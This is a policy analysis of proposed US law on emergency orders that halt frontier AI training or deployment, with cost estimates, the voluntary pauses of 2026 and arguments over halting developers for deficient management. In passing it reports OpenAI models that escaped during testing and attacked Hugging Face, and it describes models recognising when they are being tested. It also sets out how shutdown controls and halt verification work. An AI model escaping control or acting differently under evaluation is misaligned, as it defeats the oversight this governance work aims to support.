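The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Normally the company first gets notice, a hearing and an opportunity to fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary can skip these steps by explaining why in writing, but must promptly offer the company an opportunity to fix the problem afterwards.

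| Days since the order took effect | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order and must comply |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the company asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing process has ended and while the provisional order is still in force. If the company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. After that, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue a similar one unless the facts are materially different.

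At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this standard, which is probably fairly low. The Secretary also makes the decision and may choose the hearing officer, so the company does not get an independent judge at this stage.

The recipient of an emergency order cannot challenge it in court until the order is final, unless the challenge claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A halt can therefore last up to 45 days before a judge looks at the evidence. By comparison, an airline that the FAA grounds in an emergency can have an outside board review the emergency within about a week.

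The federal district court in Washington, DC, would hear all challenges to final orders. It could overturn an order that was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Suing would not suspend the order unless the court decided that it should.

An order can be limited to certain users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, and it can depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could ban the company from running the model on any computer with an internet connection until staff have reviewed the whole backlog. A management deficiency can therefore shape an order's terms and determine when it ends, but it cannot justify an order by itself. The order also covers modified copies of the model and, by default, later models that the company trains largely on the original model's outputs. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the order by retraining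 the model slightly and renaming it.

Each order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the company meets them, or once the activity would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The company can apply to have it lifted at any time and gets an answer within 14 days. To extend a final order beyond 90 days, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the current facts. Under section 8, a model can therefore return to use because the Secretary has not made that finding, even if the developer's management is no better. Peach Bottom's reactors, by contrast, stayed shut until their owner had convinced the NRC that it could run them safely.

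Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, more than the roughly $8.3 million a day that the developer in the earlier example gains from its new model. Anyone who wilfully violates an order also risks a $1 million fine and up to ten years in prison. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent, because executives cannot pass it on to shareholders.

### The only federal route to such a halt

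Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for this purpose, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. Another law could authorise such an action only by expressly mentioning section 8.

The bill's emergency-order provisions look like a response to events such as the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic. The Canary Institute guesses in its commentary that Congress wants to take back some control from the executive branch. Under the bill, the government would have to give reasons, publish its final orders with any necessary redactions, notify Congress within three days and defend the halt in court. The June directive had no comparable procedure.

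But the clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. An administration could say it was restricting a model to keep it from foreign governments, and a court would then have to decide whether this was the real reason. The clause also does not prevent halts on unrelated grounds, such as a missing registration.

The clause would complicate the Kill Switch Act too. If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security's orders would presumably rest on the same kind of risk, so they would be unenforceable unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to section 8. Giving one department the power avoids contradictory orders. However, the Canary Institute points out in its commentary that several agencies, including the FBI, would respond to a rogue model, and that the bill does not specify how they should coordinate with Commerce.

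### What critics say

The Canary Institute's commentary supports the bill but objects that the Commerce Department could not investigate. The department could not issue subpoenas or demand documents, and would depend on what developers choose to report.

This is only partly true of the largest developers. The Under Secretary can require an extra IVO assessment at any time, the developer must let the IVO see unredacted records, and officials can request the supporting materials. Together, these provisions give the government an indirect power of investigation. The objection is much stronger for the two lower tiers, which have no IVO. A company with $4 billion in revenue could train an extremely dangerous model, and the government would rely on the company's incident reports and an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework.

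According to the same commentary, the bill provides no money and places the programme under an official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. Developers' registration fees would cover the cost of registration but not technical experts. An underfunded office would probably have trouble judging the quality of an IVO's report, and even more trouble proving in 45 days that a model is about to cause a disaster.

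Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, who "may" issue an order but does not have to. Europe's Seveso directive, by contrast, makes prohibition a duty. The Secretary's only firm duty under the FRONTIER Act is to lift an order once the risk has passed.

The bill also omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. An employee at the company with the unread flags could report a safety incident confidentially to the government, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it. This omission is serious because insiders usually notice management deficiencies long before anyone else.

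Another weakness is that the Secretary could apparently issue emergency orders as soon as the bill became law, but might wait two years for the first assessment. The licensing rules could take 180 days, the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO, and the first report could follow up to six months later. This estimate assumes that the government would meet its deadline and license an IVO immediately.

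### The case for a high threshold

The sponsors have defended the bill mainly in general terms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that regulation has to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". But there are good reasons to let the Secretary stop a model only when a catastrophe is imminent.

One argument against a low threshold is the cost of a mistaken order. If a model earns its developer an extra $250 million a month, a mistaken 45-day order costs the developer about $375 million before a judge has examined the evidence. The FAA grounded Air Trek for almost a year on evidence that mostly did not hold up at the hearing. A low threshold would make such errors more common and make it easier for an administration to punish a company it dislikes.

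A high threshold may also make the IVOs more useful. An IVO protects its licence by reporting every weakness it finds, so it has a reason to over-report. Over-reporting does little harm when a finding leads only to a letter and a published summary. If any finding could stop a model, developers would contest each one and reveal as little as possible to their assessors. They would also look for the most lenient IVO, since they choose which one to hire.

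These arguments justify a high threshold for a halt, but they are not reasons to deny the government the power to order a correction, which OSHA and British inspectors have. The FRONTIER Act has reports and fines at the bottom of its pyramid and suspension at the top, but no clear power to order a developer to fix its risk monitoring by a certain date. Without that power, the company with 40,000 unread flags could keep its model connected to the internet until someone discovered what the model had been doing.

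## What stopping training or deployment would involve

A developer can stop almost anything it does with an AI model within minutes and start again later. The exception is publishing the model's weights, which nobody can reverse. The harder problems are limiting the harm to customers, checking that the developer has actually stopped, and keeping it from doing the same work with a different model.

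| Activity | What stopping means | Can the activity resume? | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Save the state of the run and free the chips | Yes, with almost no loss | Electricity use, job records |
| Later training stages | Stop the model's practice attempts as well as the training | Yes | Job records, though small runs are easy to hide |
| Internal use | Withdraw staff access and shut down running agents | Yes | Access records, interviews with staff |
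| Customer access | Switch off the service for some or all users | Yes, though some customers will have left | Try to use the model |
| Release of weights | Keep the file private | Yes, but a release that has happened is permanent | Search public hosting sites |

### Training runs

In pretraining, thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and other data. The model predicts the next piece, the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats.

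During training, the software periodically saves a checkpoint containing the model's weights, the running averages that help set the size of the next adjustments, and the run's position in the data. In a common setup, a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 14 terabytes. To resume after a stop, engineers load the latest checkpoint, losing only the work done since it was saved. They lose no work if the order lets them save once more before stopping. Chips in a large cluster fail often, so developers are used to resuming this way.

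A training run is much easier to stop than a refinery, where an abrupt halt can be dangerous, and no customer depends on an unfinished model. But the saved checkpoint is a usable model that someone could steal or the developer could quietly run, so an order should also cover how the developer stores it.

The direct cost is paying for chips that do nothing. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips that would each rent for $3 an hour. Idling it for 30 days costs

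*100,000 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $216 million*

Both inputs are round numbers for illustration. The largest clusters probably have several times as many chips, which could raise the figure above $1 billion.

The real loss would usually be smaller, because the developer can use the chips for something else. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. A company in that position could use 100,000 spare chips to serve customers. If doing so recovered 70% of the chips' rental value, the idling cost would fall to about $65 million. The delay itself might well cost more, because the developer in the earlier examples gains $250 million a month from a new model and would lose about that much by finishing 30 days late.

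Moving the chips to other work also makes the halt harder to confirm. An outsider can tell from electricity use that a whole cluster has gone idle, but not that it has switched from training to serving customers. Confirming the switch requires job records or data on traffic between chips, which is much heavier across the cluster during a large training run.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Many copies of the model run at this stage, often with access to tools. An order that stopped only the weight adjustments would leave those copies running, and they may be the more urgent danger. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still in testing.

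OpenAI has since described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The company can also cut off a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is far faster than any legal procedure, but a model attacking a website could send thousands of requests in that time.

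Small reinforcement learning runs are hard for an outsider to detect. A run on 300 chips would occupy 0.3% of the example cluster, and its electricity use would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the cluster's use.

### Internal use and customer access

To stop internal use, the company withdraws its employees' access and shuts down any agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own). An agent that stops halfway through changing a database can leave the data inconsistent, so the order might allow agents a few minutes to finish cleanly, much as British inspectors let a refinery shut down safely.

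The direct cost of a halt is fairly low if staff can go back to the previous model. Suppose a developer has 2,000 engineers who each cost $500,000 a year, and the new model makes them 10% more productive than the old one did. Losing it for a month would cost about $8.3 million in engineers' time. The developer would probably worry more about slower progress on its next model. A halt can also reduce safety if staff use the model to test safeguards or monitor other models.

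Internal use is the hardest activity to check from outside, because the same chips may serve employees and customers and the company controls the access records. Restoring access after a halt is easy, but the halt does not undo what the model has already done. The code it wrote is still in the company's systems, and engineers may have trained other models on its output.

Customer access is the easiest to check, because a regulator can open an account and try the model. A dishonest company could keep selling the model under another name, but the regulator could save the model's answers to a set of questions and compare them with the answers the supposedly different model gives.

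Much of the harm from this kind of halt falls on customers. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records could switch to an older model, but would need to test that model first. Stopping access for only some users does less harm, provided the company can tell them apart from the rest. This was apparently impractical for Anthropic under the June 2026 export controls.

### Published weights

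Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. An order can prevent this only if it comes before the weights are published. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte. Someone with a fast home connection of one gigabit per second can download that in a little over two hours. After publication, the regulator can make hosting sites delete the file, but it cannot find every private copy. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

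A developer loses little from a temporary ban on publishing a model's weights if it can still sell access to the model. Outside researchers lose more, because the weights let them study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The developer can publish the weights later if the ban proves mistaken, but it can't undo a release, so the case for acting early is strongest for weights.

### What developers stopped voluntarily in 2026

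OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be exceptionally good at hacking as signs of growing risk. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later company post, reports that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models while it improved safety and security measures.

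On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on pausing releases and limiting one model's internal use.

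| What the company stopped | What continued |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Other research and development |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Access to its current models |
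| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use during further testing |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days | Other uses of the new model, and capabilities research with older ones |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is particularly relevant to management deficiencies because the company stopped an activity over inadequate safeguards, without waiting for a concrete hazard. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before it trained a more powerful model. However, it could set its own standard and did not have to prove anything to a judge.

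The delay probably did little to slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research goes on. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay without the field slowing down. Anthropic delayed the run to make time for security work, and six weeks can provide that time even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

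Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier and its share price was already volatile.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a pretraining run and would now use its chips for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work such as pretraining and reinforcement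 learning to safety-related projects. This would be harder to fake, because a group that large would notice if nothing had changed.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company could settle such questions. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI has a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's description of the pilot, provides for a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees. Such an evaluator could ask the engineers what the cluster is doing. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a regulator would need a legal right to the same access in case a company resists.

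### When developers say they will halt

Many frontier AI frameworks state conditions under which the developer will stop developing or deploying a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had both, and only Cohere had neither. Companies revise their frameworks often, so these counts may have changed since.

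The conditions for stopping typically combine a dangerous capability with inadequate safeguards. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the company's critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a route without precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

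A management deficiency alone does not trigger these conditions, and it can keep them from being triggered when they should be. The developer in the earlier example skipped its test of a model's hacking ability, so it does not know whether its promise to stop applies.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would close this gap because a missing document would be enough to stop training, much as a missing hazard analysis keeps a new US chemical plant from starting up. For now, OpenAI treats a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as an aspiration.

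The companies themselves decide whether they have met their conditions. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. OpenAI judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were good enough. At Anthropic, Amodei would extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a condition that an outsider cannot test.

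Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. The events of late 2026 are some evidence against this objection, since both companies gave up sales or time without being ordered to. But a company that finds a voluntary halt too expensive can decide that its safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders would seldom learn how close the decision was.

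### What an order would have to specify

A government order cannot rely on whether the company is satisfied. Suppose a regulator with the necessary powers wants to suspend the model that skipped its hacking test, which is already on sale. The order might look like this:

| Part of the order | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | No customer or employee may use the model, its copies or its close successors |
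| Safety work | Named staff may run the missing test, without an internet connection and on at most 1% of the company's chips |
| Essential users | Hospitals and similar users keep access for 30 days while they move to an older model |
| Resuming | An outside assessor repeats the test, and the company shows that it can no longer release a model without one |
| Checks | The regulator tries the service daily, and the assessor inspects job and access records weekly |

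The scope of a halt depends on its purpose. This order can be narrow because the concern is one untested model. An order meant to slow the development of more capable AI would have to cover much more, since Anthropic's delay shows that stopping only a pretraining run has little effect. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for improving their safety.

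The exemption for safety work is the easiest part to abuse. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies to research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. An engineer who makes training more stable for a safety experiment also makes it more stable for the next product. A limit on chips avoids arguments about the engineer's aim, although choosing the right limit is guesswork.

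The conditions for resuming should cover the management failure as well as the model. If the assessor runs the test the company skipped and finds the model harmless, there is little reason to keep customers waiting. But if the release procedure stays the same, the company could skip the test again next time. The regulator could let the model return at once and require the company to prove its new procedure before the next release. Amodei wants any power to block models to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but still expects contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

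### Whether the work would move elsewhere

A common objection to halts is that the work simply continues with another model, at another company or in another country.

Moving to another model is the easiest of the three. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be delayed if developers waited before using each new model for AI research. A 14-day wait would delay it by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

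US developers are also so closely matched that a long halt at one could quickly hand its customers and its lead to another. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement may be hard to reach. Rules that apply to every large developer would reduce this problem.

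Work could also shift to China, whose models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind by Amodei's estimate. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less to steal and weaker US models to distil (train their own models on the outputs). This is plausible, but Chinese companies would slow only partly, since they also make progress of their own. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

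The objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to slow AI as a whole, but it is much weaker against an order that stops one company from running an untested model. When a regulator closes a dangerous refinery, other refineries sell more petrol, but the closure still protects the people who live nearby. With AI, the people at risk may live anywhere, so the regulator also has to ask whether the company that takes over the work manages it any better.

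## Should a finding of deficient management be enough to halt an AI developer?

A management deficiency should probably be enough to stop a developer from expanding, for example by releasing a new model or starting a larger training run, if the deficiency concerns a catastrophic risk and the developer has had a fair chance to fix it. Withdrawing a model people already use is much harder to justify without evidence that the model is dangerous.

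Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to test its main model's hacking ability every six months, because it keeps giving the model better tools. It misses the January test. In March its outside auditor reports that the testing team is too small and that nobody has the authority to hold back an upgrade when a test is late. The company ignores the report and misses the July test too. No incident has occurred. The company plans to start a larger training run in October and release a new model in December.

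Nobody knows whether the upgraded model is dangerous. Halting it may cost the developer months of sales over a harmless product, while waiting leaves the public to bear the risk. Four approaches divide these risks differently between the developer and the public. None of their supporters discusses this exact case, so the orders in the table are inferences.

| Approach | What the regulator would order |
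|---|---|
| The developer must prove it is safe | Stop using and developing the model until the company has run the test and dealt with the auditor's finding |
| Evidence of a hazard first | Run the missing test now, and restrict the model only if the result is alarming |
| Graded limits | No upgrades, new releases or larger training runs until the company has fixed both faults |
| No power to halt | Publish the failures and pay a fine |

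### Making the developer prove it is safe

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that a company developing high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that it keeps certain risks below set thresholds. A gap in the company's proof could then be enough to stop it, even if the regulator had not found a danger.

As part of that proof, the company might have to provide evidence about its management as well as the model, showing that it protects the weights from theft, can respond to an emergency and has a good safety culture. Wasil and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of how to assess culture. Its reviewers watch how staff at nuclear plants work, interview them and study the plant's past decisions. A developer might similarly need a high enough safety culture score from independent assessors.

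This makes sense because tests of the model miss some dangers. Even a model that behaves perfectly can become dangerous if thieves copy it and remove its safeguards. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger space shuttle disaster. He warned that earlier flights with damaged seals had not shown the seals were safe, since nobody fully understood the damage. The developer's months without an incident are similarly weak evidence of safety.

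The main difficulty is that perhaps no developer can supply the proof. Wasil and colleagues suggest an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Reactor designers face a comparable demand, but they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no such data. If they relied on experience alone, *n* years without a disaster would show with 95% confidence only that the annual chance is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 years without a disaster.

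A regulator that insisted on the number would therefore have to stop every developer, even the well-managed ones. The approach can work only if the regulator also accepts less precise evidence, such as tests of whether engineers can predict how their model will behave in new situations.

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026), of the think tank Third Way, makes a narrower case for mandatory review before release, comparing frontier models to medicines and nuclear energy. A model that failed the review could not go on sale. He objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. He focuses on whether the model is safe, so he is less clearly committed to a halt over deficient management alone. But his reviewers could hardly approve the December release if the company couldn't produce a current hacking test.

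Sexton acknowledges that government reviews can be slow. The June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A mandatory 30-day review would cost the developer in the earlier examples about $250 million per model, unless the review took place during the company's own final tests.

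### Waiting for evidence of a hazard

The FRONTIER Act would allow a halt only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act's test seems looser. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes it as covering systems that officials consider capable of catastrophic harm. That could include a model nobody is misusing yet.

Just Security has argued for a power to pause a release when a model crosses a defined threshold of harm, and considers California's line of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage reasonable. The regulator would test the model when the developer wanted to release it widely, much as bank regulators run stress tests, and would not interfere in training. (The same article also suggests licensing very large training runs, so its position is not purely one of waiting for a hazard.)

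The best argument for waiting for a tangible problem before halting a developer is that a halt is certain to harm customers and staff, while a missed deadline may never hurt anyone. Courts also prefer this approach, which is why Seveso officials look for such a problem before they close a plant.

But if the law requires evidence of a hazard, the developer in our example is better off skipping its tests, because the regulator then has no alarming result to find. The regulator therefore needs the power to run the missing test itself, as the European Commission can. It might then know within weeks whether the model is good at hacking.

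If the model passed, the developer could continue, but still nobody would have the authority to hold back the next upgrade. This approach deals with the missed test much better than with the auditor's finding.

### Limiting expansion first

Anthropic (2026) proposed something close to graded limits in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Under one of its options, a government agency could act on any of four violations:

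- The company has not completed and published a required report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

Only the last of these requires evidence of a hazard. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, "in extreme cases", restrictions on models already in use. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the framework, Amodei also says the government should be able to block dangerous deployments.

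The two missed tests would probably make the six-monthly risk report that Anthropic wants to make compulsory incomplete, so the agency could block the December release. The ignored audit finding would not be grounds for blocking it, because the list does not include failing to correct a known fault. This is a serious omission, since ignoring a known fault is better evidence of bad management than a late report.

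Limiting a developer's expansion is much cheaper for it than a full halt. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion would lose about $2.5 billion in sales for each month that all its models were off the market. Delaying its next model would cost about $250 million a month in the earlier example, and existing customers could keep using the current models. The FAA took a similar approach when it capped Boeing's production rate until the company improved its quality control.

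Anthropic's proposal concerns deployment, but a regulator could apply the same idea to other activities:

| Limit | The deficiency it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrades to existing models | Overdue tests | The current version may already be dangerous |
| No new releases | Unreliable release decisions | The company can still use the new model internally |
| No training run larger than the company's largest so far | Weak security or planning | Smaller runs can also produce dangerous models |
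| Restricted internal use, such as no internet access | Poor monitoring | Outsiders cannot easily check it |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the weakness of limits on training runs with o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. A cap based on computing power alone would probably have missed it.

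In our example, stopping upgrades may not be enough, because the company has upgraded the model several times since the last test. The regulator could require the company to go back to the last tested version. Customers would lose some features for a few weeks, but they would still have a working product.

### Relying on disclosure, fines and liability

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, test the most capable ones before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

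Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would still be held to account in other ways. They would have to publish CAISI's findings and their response, and undergo annual audits of their internal controls. They would face consequences for breaking the rules and could be liable for severe harm. In our example, the public would learn of the missed tests, and the company would probably pay a penalty.

The case for this approach is partly practical. CAISI will need time to build expertise, and a power to block releases is dangerous if the agency holding it cannot judge them well. OpenAI also wants to protect staged model releases and avoid a single gatekeeper.

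In the Institute for Security and Technology commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) accepts that keeping a government censor out of release decisions has value. But Khan objects that paying for a catastrophe afterwards does not undo it, and that the deadline rule makes the safeguard weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline, instead of letting the company proceed automatically.

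Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $500 billion in damage, it could pay for at most 40% of it. Managers who consider only the company's own losses would treat the disaster as less than half as bad as it is.

OpenAI may have changed its mind since June. Under the documentation rule it proposed in September, a missing document could halt training.

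### Whether poor management predicts disaster

Investigators often find bad management behind an accident, but this does not show how many badly managed companies have accidents. The FAA's estimate that a safety management system could have mitigated 35 fatal or serious accidents has the same weakness, because it covers only accidents that happened. There are too few AI developers to measure how often bad management leads to catastrophe, and no AI catastrophes have occurred.

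Even if deficient management is strongly linked to disasters, nearly every halt based on it would look unnecessary afterwards. Suppose a badly managed developer has a 3% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a well-managed one 0.5%. If a regulator halted 100 badly managed developers for a year, about 97 of them would not have caused a disaster anyway.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad the disaster could be. A one-month halt that costs the developer $250 million breaks even if it reduces the chance of disaster by the following amounts:

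| Damage from the disaster | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25 percentage points |
| $50 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| $500 billion | 0.05 percentage points |

If the halt led the developer to fix its management, the annual risk in this example would fall by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction would easily justify the cost of the halt for the two larger disasters, but not for the smallest. The calculation leaves out losses to customers and assumes that the halt improves management. Still, it suggests that a regulator can reasonably act on a fairly weak predictor, but only if the possible disaster is large enough.

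For some risks, the management deficiency is nearly the hazard itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples such as failing to vet staff who could sabotage safety systems, or secretly abolishing an internal check. No test of a model would find either problem. They argue that the law should therefore cover the whole company, but they take no position on halts.

How much management matters also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is right, poor management is probably the most important warning sign. But if even excellent companies cannot reliably control very capable models, good management offers much less assurance, and a regulator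 needs other grounds for halting a developer.

### Whether anyone would see the danger in time

Inspectors at the Hungarian fertiliser plant could smell the leak. Some AI hazards are also fairly easy to detect. For example, an evaluator can give a model hacking tasks and see whether it succeeds.

A tendency to deceive is harder to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge mainly during training, when they are also hardest to measure. Wasil and colleagues add that models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognizes a test.

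One could argue for waiting to halt a developer, since hazards usually give some warning before a catastrophe, but the warning can itself be harmful. In July 2026, the public learned of a serious weakness without mass casualties, though only after OpenAI's escaped models had attacked Hugging Face. Waiting is also a poor strategy against theft or publication of the weights, since no order can bring back every copy.

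This is a good reason to act on a management deficiency when the deficiency affects checks that would reveal a hazard, such as the missed hacking tests. It is not a reason to act on a late report about the company's charitable donations, even if the company is badly managed.

### Whether a court could review the decision

In 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* concluded that general-purpose AI had no well-established safety engineering practices and that methods for assessing its risks were too immature for good quantitative analysis. In June 2026, Khan found that the field still had no agreed way to measure loss of control and hardly any auditors qualified to examine a frontier developer.

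Definitions may take years to settle. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents count.

A judge would therefore struggle to decide whether a developer's safety management is adequate, but could easily decide whether the company ran a test by the promised date and whether it responded to its auditor. In our example, the judge would have to decide little else.

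Companies may learn to satisfy whoever judges them on paper alone. A developer could run a weak test on time and send the auditor only a polite letter. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by having an outside evaluator review the company's risk report and publish any disagreement. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself rather than build an industry of private assessors. That would cost money, and Sexton, who puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, wants at least $100 million a year.

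### Candour, political misuse and careless rivals

A company that fears a halt may stop looking for faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem about laws that apply only once a model has dangerous properties, because such laws give developers a reason not to investigate. The objection is weaker when regulators can act on missed tests instead of waiting for a hazard, because they can then penalise a company for not looking.

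Acting on audit findings poses a greater risk to candour, because developers might look for lenient auditors, as they might with IVOs. The regulator can reduce this risk by penalising companies only for findings they fail to correct, much as the FAA generally does not penalise companies that disclose and fix their own violations. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

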